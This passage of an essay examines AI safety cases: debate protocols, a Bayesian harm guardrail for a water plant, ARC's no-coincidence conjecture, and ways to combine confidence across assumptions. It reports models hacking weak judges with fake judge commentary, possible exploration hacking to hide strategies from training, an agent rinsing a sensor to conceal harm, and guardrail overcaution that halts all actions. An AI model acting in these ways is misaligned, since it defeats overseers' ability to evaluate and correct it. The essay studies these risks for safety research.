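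The theorem needs judges who are reliable on the final questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one of them true. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Individual judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer unopposed. Weighted voting among several people did better than individual judges, at 65.3%.

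The safety case would mostly use an AI model in place of human judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. The results for AI judges are less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance. None of the AI juries did significantly better after debate. In panels made up of copies of the same model, members of a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of a mistaken minority corrected theirs, as you'd expect if the jurors shared a bias.

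*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. The paper reports tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, in which a critic helped the judge in three pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to treat the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairs is a small sample, but a developer could check whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

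These experiments used debaters that had received no debate training. Training makes a judge's weaknesses matter more, because it rewards any behavior that exploits them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert fake commentary written as if by the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With an opponent, it didn't learn to do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, while the accuracy of the model trained without an opponent peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%.

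This is the best evidence so far that debate training can work. But the critic learned to exploit the judge by overwhelming it with long criticisms, until the researchers imposed a word limit. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because judges in other subjects may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. None of these results is direct evidence about the prover-estimator protocol, since all the experiments used simpler forms of debate.

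### Truths that nobody can argue for step by step

An experienced researcher may know, without being able to prove it, that a project won't work. This knowledge comes from having seen many similar projects fail, and it doesn't break down into subclaims that a judge could check. Buhl and colleagues accept this objection and think it especially plausible for AI research, where a lot depends on taste. They answer that it limits the questions debate can handle. The theorem doesn't cover such truths because they lack a checkable proof.

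That answer is a bigger concession than it may seem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people is likely to lie less in computing power than in having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If so, debate can't handle many of the questions on which the company most needs the agent's help. The paper concludes that learning should be central to research on how people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

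Buhl and colleagues worry more about the reverse case, a false conclusion with a convincing step-by-step argument. A debater could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, as in the argument that the Desert Bank is beside a river. A judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Some older protocols catch this by questioning a debater about the same term in different places, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine the two approaches.

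### Whether training explores enough

The theorem describes debaters at equilibrium, but a model might be able to deliberately avoid the equilibrium. Training can't reward a winning counterargument that the model never tries, for example to conceal it from humans. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee against this a major gap.

The paper suggests several ways to close this gap. A developer could train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. A developer could also let a trusted model make many attempts at each question and check whether the best of them beat the trained model's performance, or hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her to see whether her reward falls. None of these methods exists in a reliable form. The paper argues that the problem is at least well defined, because missed reward can be measured without defining scheming.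 This seems right, but missed reward is only worth measuring if the reward is right, so every doubt about the judges applies here too.

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues provide a little evidence. When they instructed the model to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak. They describe this as a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to hide a strategy of its own might be much harder to shift. They also played earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other. Both sides seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, without cycling through strategies, which is the sort of evidence C3.2 requires.

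It isn't evidence of a global equilibrium, though, because accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with the answer key. When the researchers trained the critic directly to mark solutions right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy. If that is why training stalled, the cause was ordinary and doesn't suggest that the model was holding anything back. This counts slightly against C4.2, the hunch that exploration hacking is the main worry. A developer who ruled out exploration hacking would still have to show that training hadn't simply got stuck.

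## A Bayesian bound on harm and an unproved conjecture as starting points

Developers would use debate to shape what a model learns. They could also leave the model unchanged and add a guardrail, a program that checks each action beforehand and rejects any that looks too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on harm that such a guardrail could use. Nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm, because that depends on how the world works. The paper therefore considers many theories of the world and relies on a pessimistic one that still fits the evidence.

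### Relying on a pessimistic theory

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control the valves and chemical doses at a treatment plant, and the agent proposes opening a valve. The guardrail contains a Bayesian learner with three theories of how the plant works. The learner gave each theory the same starting probability, called the prior, then raised or lowered it based on the plant's records to get the posterior.

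| Theory | Posterior | Chance that opening the valve makes the water unsafe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of 2.57%. But if theory C is the true one, the real risk is 40%.

The simpler of the two main bounds is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Call the theory with the largest product the cautious theory, which here is C. After enough observations,

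chance of harm under the true theory ≤ chance of harm under the cautious theory

The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. From then on,

posterior(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(true) gives the bound. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and the company can't tell from its records whether it has enough.

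An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data usually aren't independent. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times the theory's prior, however long the agent runs. This is because 1/posterior(true) never rises on average, and a positive quantity with that property has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold.

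The bound for dependent data uses a set of plausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory in the set

for every action at every time. In the example, each prior is 1/3. For δ = 5%, α must be below 1.67%, so theory C stays in the set and the bound is 40%. It falls to 2% only once the evidence has pushed C's posterior below α.

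Bengio and colleagues also proved a weaker bound that doesn't require a set. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior, which gives 120% here.

### A gambling machine that explodes

To test these guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features earn points. A pull earns one point for each scoring feature the lever has, plus random noise that averages zero. If a single pull earns too much, the machine explodes and the game ends, so scoring points conflicts with staying safe. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

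One guardrail used the true risk of every pull, taken from the hidden list. With a low enough cut-off, there were almost no explosions. When it allowed pulls with a risk of up to 10%, explosions were common. If every pull carried a 10% risk, 93% of full 25-pull games would include an explosion. Keeping the chance of an explosion below 5% per game would require a cut-off of about 0.2%.

The guardrail that used the set of plausible theories was very sensitive to α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and few points. With α near 1, it rejected few pulls and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

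The guarantee seems to apply only where the guardrail is nearly useless. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024, and a guarantee with 95% probability requires an α below 0.00005. With larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer pulls. When a pull's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk.

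The simulation also satisfies the hardest assumptions by design. The true list is always among the 1,024, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, and nobody could overlook an explosion. The results are good evidence of how much caution reduces performance, but they don't show that those assumptions would hold at a water plant.

### From the bound to the water plant

The company wants to claim that each action the agent takes has at most a 0.1% chance of making the water unsafe. The guardrail rejects an action if its chance of harm under any theory in the set is above a cut-off.

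| Bridging assumption | Kind | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The theories include a true one with a prior of at least p, and α is below δ × p | Hypotheses | None for anything as complicated as a town's water supply |
| The software finds every theory in the set and the highest risk among them, or errs only towards caution | Training | Tests on small problems with known answers |
| "Harm" in the theories means unsafe water, and the records of it are right | Meaning | Separate water tests |
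| δ plus the cut-off is at most 0.1% | Constants | The company chooses both |
| Every action goes through the guardrail, and rejecting one does no harm | Dangers | Hazard analysis |
| The proof is correct | Proof | A short argument from a standard inequality |

The fourth row includes δ because the bound may fail with that probability. A cut-off of 0.1% would therefore be too high, but 0.05% for both the cut-off and δ would work. No row covers persistence, because a theory in the dependent-data theorem describes the whole future, including any changes to the plant. The first row therefore has to cover those changes too.

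This makes the first row very demanding, since a true theory has to give the right probabilities for everything the learner will ever observe. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when none of the learner's theories is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40%. The learner will swing forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. In other cases the posterior settles on whichever theories fit the data best, but a theory can fit years of ordinary records and still be wrong about a rare accident.

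Adding more theories makes it likelier that one of them is true, but it also lets in absurd ones. One such theory agrees with the true one about everything so far but adds that the next action, whatever it is, will poison the town. No past record counts against it, so if its prior is a millionth of the true theory's, its posterior will be too. If the true theory's prior is one in a billion and δ is 0.05%, α must be below one in two trillion. Once the true theory is well supported, the absurd one is easily plausible enough to stay in the set, and the guardrail rejects every action. After each harmless action, another theory of the same sort can replace it. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions might help.

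An agent that can't act isn't necessarily safe. In the simulation, the game ended when the guardrail rejected every lever, but a water plant that stops adding chlorine could make people ill.

Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic collection of theories, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to estimate it. They cite work on causal models and language models, some of it by members of their team, as a sign that this is feasible, but they expect finding the set of plausible theories to be much harder. The estimates will also contain errors, and an agent may learn where the guardrail underestimates risk, much as the model in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments learned to exploit its judge.

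A subtler problem is that harm and the record of harm can differ. Suppose the company relies on a sensor that detects unsafe water. One theory predicts when the water will be unsafe, and another predicts when the sensor will report it as unsafe. While the sensor works, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the right one. If the agent ever rinses the sensor with clean water to hide a problem, the data will favour the theory about the sensor's reports. A partial remedy is to include tampering in the definition of harm and make α small enough that both theories will very probably still be in the set when the agent first considers tampering. The guardrail can then reject that first attempt.

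The company may also want a claim about a whole year. Over *n* actions, the chance of harm is at most

δ + *n* × cut-off

δ appears only once because the guarantee covers all the actions together. For 10,000 actions and a limit of 0.1%, the company could set δ at 0.05% and the cut-off at one in 20 million. This works only if the harm from each action includes its later effects. Deleting one of three backups did no immediate damage in the file-server example, and draining a reserve tank might do none until the next drought.

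### A conjecture about coincidences

The Bayesian chain begins with a theorem, but a chain could also begin with an unproved conjecture, such as the one in *A computational no-coincidence principle* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC took the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, there should be some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

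ARC's formal version is about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. The circuit takes in 3*n* bits (zeros and ones) and puts out 3*n* bits. Say that it has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking algorithm V with these features:

- V receives a circuit and a string of advice, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it receives.
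- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

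Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is essentially the hope that the other circuits with the property also have it for a reason, even if no human could follow that reason.

This matters for safety because property P is a claim that something never happens in a system with too many inputs to test them all. "This network never helps anyone poison a reservoir" is the same sort of claim. As with the file servers, no realistic amount of testing could establish a failure rate below one in a billion. ARC wants to estimate the rate from the network's weights instead, even if nobody has ever seen the network fail.

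Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes these estimates as "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that the cases you haven't examined resemble the ones you have. In one of its examples, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 80, sampling would give an estimate of 80/1,000, or 0.08. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores behave like independent coin flips, so the 1,000 results are no evidence about the other billion numbers, and the estimate is 80/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

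The coin-flip assumption might be wrong. ARC is betting that whenever an assumption like this fails, it fails for a reason, and that someone could correct the estimate by supplying that reason as advice. If large failures could happen for no reason, some networks would be dangerous in ways that no such analysis could find.

### From the conjecture to a trained network

Suppose a developer wants to claim that, over the next year, a network's chance of doing something catastrophic will be at most one in a billion per request.

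| Bridging assumption | Kind | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| The no-coincidence conjecture is true | Theorem | An intuition that some researchers share, but no proof |
| Something similar is true of failure rates in trained networks | Hypotheses | The same intuition |
| Developers can find a good estimator and the advice that it needs | Training | An estimator for simple networks with random weights |
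| The estimate stays accurate when developers train the network to lower it | Hypotheses | A plan to monitor training |
| The description of the inputs fits what users will send | Persistence | Samples of real requests |
| "Catastrophic" has a mathematical definition that matches what people mean by it | Meaning | None |
| The estimate is below one in a billion | Constants | A calculation, once there is an estimator |

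The second row covers more than a change from circuits to networks. The conjecture guarantees that every circuit with property P has an explanation that V accepts, but it allows V to accept explanations for some circuits without P. ARC's example is a reversible circuit that leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, which has roughly a 37% chance of having P. V must accept an explanation for each such circuit that has P. The only explanation available is probably that the first *n* bits stay the same, which is also true of the other 63%, so V would accept those too.

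A developer making a safety case needs to know that a network with an accepted explanation is safe, but the conjecture would only show the converse, that safe networks have explanations. The 99% condition limits how often V accepts random circuits, but a trained network is far from random. ARC's plan is to estimate a failure rate instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and for these circuits the estimate could be 63%. The developer then has to rely on the estimator's accuracy, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

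The conjecture also doesn't include a method for finding the explanations. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a short explanation might still exist for anyone who had the original weights, but nobody could find it by studying the scrambled ones. ARC therefore plans to monitor all of training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

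So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network when its inputs are random noise. The algorithm is more efficient than sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. This is real progress, but the harder task is to detect structure that training has put into the weights and turn it into advice. The ARC overview says that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

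He also reports that ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, though that problem now looks like a series of manageable technical questions. ARC would be content to learn about users from samples, because nobody has shaped them to look good to the network's developers, as training may have shaped the network. ARC has also recently spent very little time on how to define good and bad behaviour, which he considers the most neglected part of its work.

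### What a conjecture adds to a chain

An unproved conjecture is an exact mathematical statement, unlike an assumption about a water plant, so a single proof can settle it for everyone who relies on it.

This happened to the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as roughly the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Theorists had used it to prove many conditional theorems. One concerns dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A well-known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows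 how to solve quickly.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, along with a version checked in Lean. This removed one assumption from each of those conditional theorems. Concluding that no fast algorithm exists still requires assuming that P ≠ NP, which is unproved. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding them.

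Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that before the proof, his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, but many of her colleagues did. The release that included the proof also contained direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications, so those results don't depend on it. In November, an AI proof of another conjecture meant that a 2009 theorem about quantum computers no longer relied on an unproved assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the theorem rules out a large quantum advantage on most inputs for a broad class of yes-or-no problems.

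A refutation can remove support just as suddenly. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, states that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in late October. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), there was a simpler one by the end of November. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. Those theorems are still valid, but they can no longer be used to establish their conclusions because their premise is false. The conclusions may still be true for other reasons.

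There may also be no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just does an exhaustive search when a puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that could fit in a computer. A safety case that relied on puzzles of realistic size being hard would need a new argument, but the system would be no less safe than before.

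### How much survival is worth

The usual reason to trust an unproved conjecture is that clever people have tried and failed to refute it. Cryptographers rely heavily on such evidence. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Its security depended on the unproved assumption that nobody could forge signatures efficiently, and it had survived two years of expert review.

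In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on a cryptographic scheme, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and cut the scheme's key strength in half. Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

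The attack used a previously unnoticed symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the signatures. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key of a small challenge version in under four hours on one server. HAWK, which no product was using, had passed many stages of selection, according to the French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, but its designers withdrew it at once.

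Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance the two years of review should have given. Let *t* be the probability that a conjecture is true before anyone examines it, and let *m* be the probability that a false conjecture would have survived the same examination. After it survives,

probability that it is true = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*)

Starting from 50%, survival raises the probability to 91% if *m* is 10%, but only to 67% if *m* is 50%. HAWK suggests that *m* for expert review of a new scheme is higher than people thought. But it is only one case, and the same project provides some evidence on the other side, since AES, a much older and more widely used cipher, survived. The model made an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster, but even that attack remains impractical. In December, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM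 and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two adopted standards, both of which are still secure.

Age alone isn't enough either. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, Quanta Magazine reports. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of another longstanding conjecture, due to Alain Connes. These examples show that decades of human effort can miss a counterexample that an AI system can find, though they don't show how often old conjectures are false, because people hear most about the surprising cases. Someone who relies on a conjecture in a safety case should record who has tried to refute it, how recently, and with what tools. If nobody has tried with a strong AI model, that is an assurance deficit, and one that is fairly cheap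 to reduce at HAWK's price.

Survival is much weaker evidence for the no-coincidence conjecture than it was for HAWK. ARC published the conjecture in early 2025, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have proved or refuted it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen it, which doesn't make it any more likely to be true. A refutation would be extremely hard to find even if the conjecture were false. ARC points out that the conjecture is a much weaker version of NP = coNP. If NP = coNP were true, every circuit with property P would have a short proof that it has the property, and V would only have to check that proof. Refuting the conjecture would therefore normally require proving NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP. So *m* is close to 1, and the lack of a refutation is almost no evidence that the conjecture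 is true.

The exception is that property P might turn out not to be a coincidence. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks ARC would then have to abandon its conjecture. But he thinks it very likely that almost all random reversible circuits lack the property, which would follow from a standard conjecture that they behave like random scrambling.

A proof may never come either. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. Researchers might find a V that works and never be able to prove that it does. The best evidence would then come from small cases, where they could look for the structure in a simple computation and check whether it corrects the estimate. The ARC overview says that good examples of this would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

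## How confidence falls along a chain of assumptions

Most bridging assumptions are like unproved conjectures in that people can only judge how likely they are to be true. The chain holds only if all of them are true, so a developer who is fairly sure of each one may still have little reason to believe the conclusion.

### Two rules for combining doubts

Suppose that premises B₁ to Bₙ together imply a claim C. If all the premises are true, C is true, so

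confidence in C ≥ probability that all *n* premises are true

The sign is ≥ because C might be true even if an assumption is false. For example, the file-server system could get through the year without losing data even if the administrators were more careless than the company assumed.

If the premises are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. This gives the product rule:

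confidence in C ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The sum of doubts works without independence. The doubt in a premise, d, is 1 − p. If C is false, at least one premise must be false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, because adding them up counts a situation twice if two premises are false in it. So

doubt in C ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Bloomfield and Rushby take this rule from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who proved that in any valid argument the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Their example is a step with five subclaims and a side-claim, each at 0.95. The product rule gives 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70. The two rules give similar results when the total doubt is small. With 20 premises at 0.95, the product is 0.36, but the doubts add up to 1, so the second rule gives a lower bound of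 0.

Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a case in which every claim above the bottom level rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, with 99% confidence in each claim at the bottom. By the product rule, confidence at the top is 96% with one layer of argument, 85% with two, 52% with three and 7% with four. These results depend only on the claims at the bottom, of which the four-layer case has 256.

### Premises that fail together

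The product rule can be wrong in either direction. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the claims that programs sharing a computer can't disturb each other's timing and that they can't disturb each other's memory. The same operating-system kernel may enforce both. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and only a kernel fault that breaks both could make either false. Then the chance that both are true is 90%, but the product rule gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%.

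Shared causes of failure therefore make it more likely that all the assumptions in a chain are true, because the failures overlap. The opposite can happen when a company has time to check only one of two assumptions, so that when one is false, the other tends to be true. If the failures never overlap, the chance that both assumptions are true is exactly 1 minus the sum of the doubts.

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby supposed that any reasonable estimate would fall between the values given by the two rules, but the value in the kernel example is above both. The only general upper limit on the chance that all the premises are true is the confidence in the least certain one. For the step with six premises, each at 95% confidence, that chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

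### Seven components of a cybersecurity case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The top claim is that if an AI system makes a new kind of attack possible, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer shuts the system down within one day of the top claim becoming false. Each subclaim has a side-claim, and so does the step that combines them, which makes seven components.

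Barrett and colleagues made up confidences for illustration, such as 60% for the evidence about monitoring. These gave a confidence in the whole fragment of about 20% under the product rule and zero under the sum-of-doubts rule. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they would need about 99.3% in each of the seven components under either rule. They think this would be extremely difficult for claims about what people will do in future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

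Barrett and colleagues caution that the fragment is part of a much larger case, so the real requirement would be stricter, and that even 95% may be too low for the most serious harms. They also note that a different kind of argument might do better, and that both rules lower confidence with each added claim, although a longer chain of better-supported steps can give more confidence. The three subclaims aren't independent, since they all depend on the same budget, staff and research. This affects only the product rule, although Barrett and colleagues treat it as a problem for both. One minus the sum of the doubts is a valid lower limit on confidence even when the subclaims are dependent.

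The file-server chain also has seven assumptions, but the company doesn't have to divide the doubt equally among them. The proof and the decision counter are almost certain, so it could assign nearly all of a 5% allowance for doubt to the two hard assumptions, about training and constants, which would each need about 97.5% confidence. In the debate sketch, an equal split over 17 leaf claims would require 99.7% confidence in each, and four of them have no evidence.

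In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give very low values for large cases and take little account of why an argument has several subclaims. In their new method, the formula depends on that reason. The table shows some of their results for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

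| Rule | Where it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All three must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| Product | All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Conditional chain | All three must be true, and each builds on the ones before | 76% |
| Average | Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible circumstances | 85% |
| Product of doubts | Each supports the conclusion in a different way, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

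For the conditional chain, they assumed that the second subclaim is 89% likely if the first is true, and that the third is 95% likely if the first two are true. The cybersecurity fragment is a chain of this kind, because staff can respond to an attack only after someone detects it. Its subclaims already have this conditional form, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying their confidences is exactly right.

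Bridging assumptions must all be true, so only the methods in the first three rows suit them. An average would let well-supported assumptions make up for a false one.

### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to get the starting numbers. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Instead of experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed steady.

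They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often events happened than the site's human forecasts were. They then asked the panel about doubts other researchers had raised about the cybersecurity case. It gave a 69% probability to the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 19% to the worry that a model might scheme to get around the training used to test it. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

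This shows that the method is repeatable, not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play. The test is also too small to support the confidence levels that the safety case needs. If 100 claims were each 99.3% likely to be true, fewer than one would be false on average. If each were 98% likely, the average would be two, and a test of 100 questions could hardly distinguish the two cases.

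### When the argument is less reliable than its conclusion

The numbers so far measure confidence in a claim, which may itself contain a probability, such as "the chance of a disaster this year is at most one in a million". A developer with 99% confidence in that claim still needs to know the chance of a disaster.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument is sound. The total is

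risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose a theorem and its bridging assumptions give a risk of one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that one of the assumptions is false. If so, the theorem doesn't limit the risk, and someone has to estimate the risk without it.

| Risk if the assumption is false | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
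| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 500,000 |

In the first row, the total is a thousand times the calculated risk. If a better theorem lowered the calculated risk to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. Halving the doubt about the assumption would halve the total, and so would a separate safeguard that halved the risk when the assumption is false.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is tiny, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower. They accept that for ordinary estimates it could just as easily be lower. In the example, correcting a flaw could lower the estimate by at most one in a million.

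Ord and colleagues apply the formula to a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US. Some people had worried that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. A 1999 paper put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the paper's argument. If each had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

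The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on planets and stars having survived collisions with cosmic rays for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we would find ourselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed, so our own survival is weak evidence of safety. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the machine is dangerous.

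A 1% chance of a false assumption may be too low an estimate for alignment theory. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and others, who used a statistical model to estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from a different field, cover whole papers rather than single assumptions, and leave out the many flawed papers that are never retracted. In alignment theory, the main theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong for a year after publication, and its assumptions are far less certain than its proof.

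A false assumption can also lead to a wrong prediction when the theory is right. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

### What a second argument can add

An additional argument can lower the remaining risk by covering some of the cases where the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues describe a safety case of this kind for the Large Hadron Collider, which people worried might create dangerous black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black holes would vanish at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that did us no harm. If that is wrong too, the survival of very dense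 stars shows that dangerous black holes don't form.

If two arguments for the same claim each give 90% confidence and fail independently, together they give 99%, because we can multiply their 10% doubts to get a 1% chance that both fail. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against assuming independence. They model a safety system that should fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument relies on testing, and the other on a proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof is about the wrong behaviour, and the testers' standard for a correct answer is probably wrong too because it comes from the same specification.

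Shared causes of failure make a chain of assumptions more likely to hold, but they make a backup argument less useful. Suppose that debate training and a Bayesian guardrail each support the same claim with 90% confidence, and that half of each argument's 10% chance of failure comes from the possibility that people have misjudged what counts as harm. The chance that both arguments fail is then about 5.3%, rather than the 1% it would be if they failed independently. A third argument that depended on the same judgement couldn't bring that chance below 5%.

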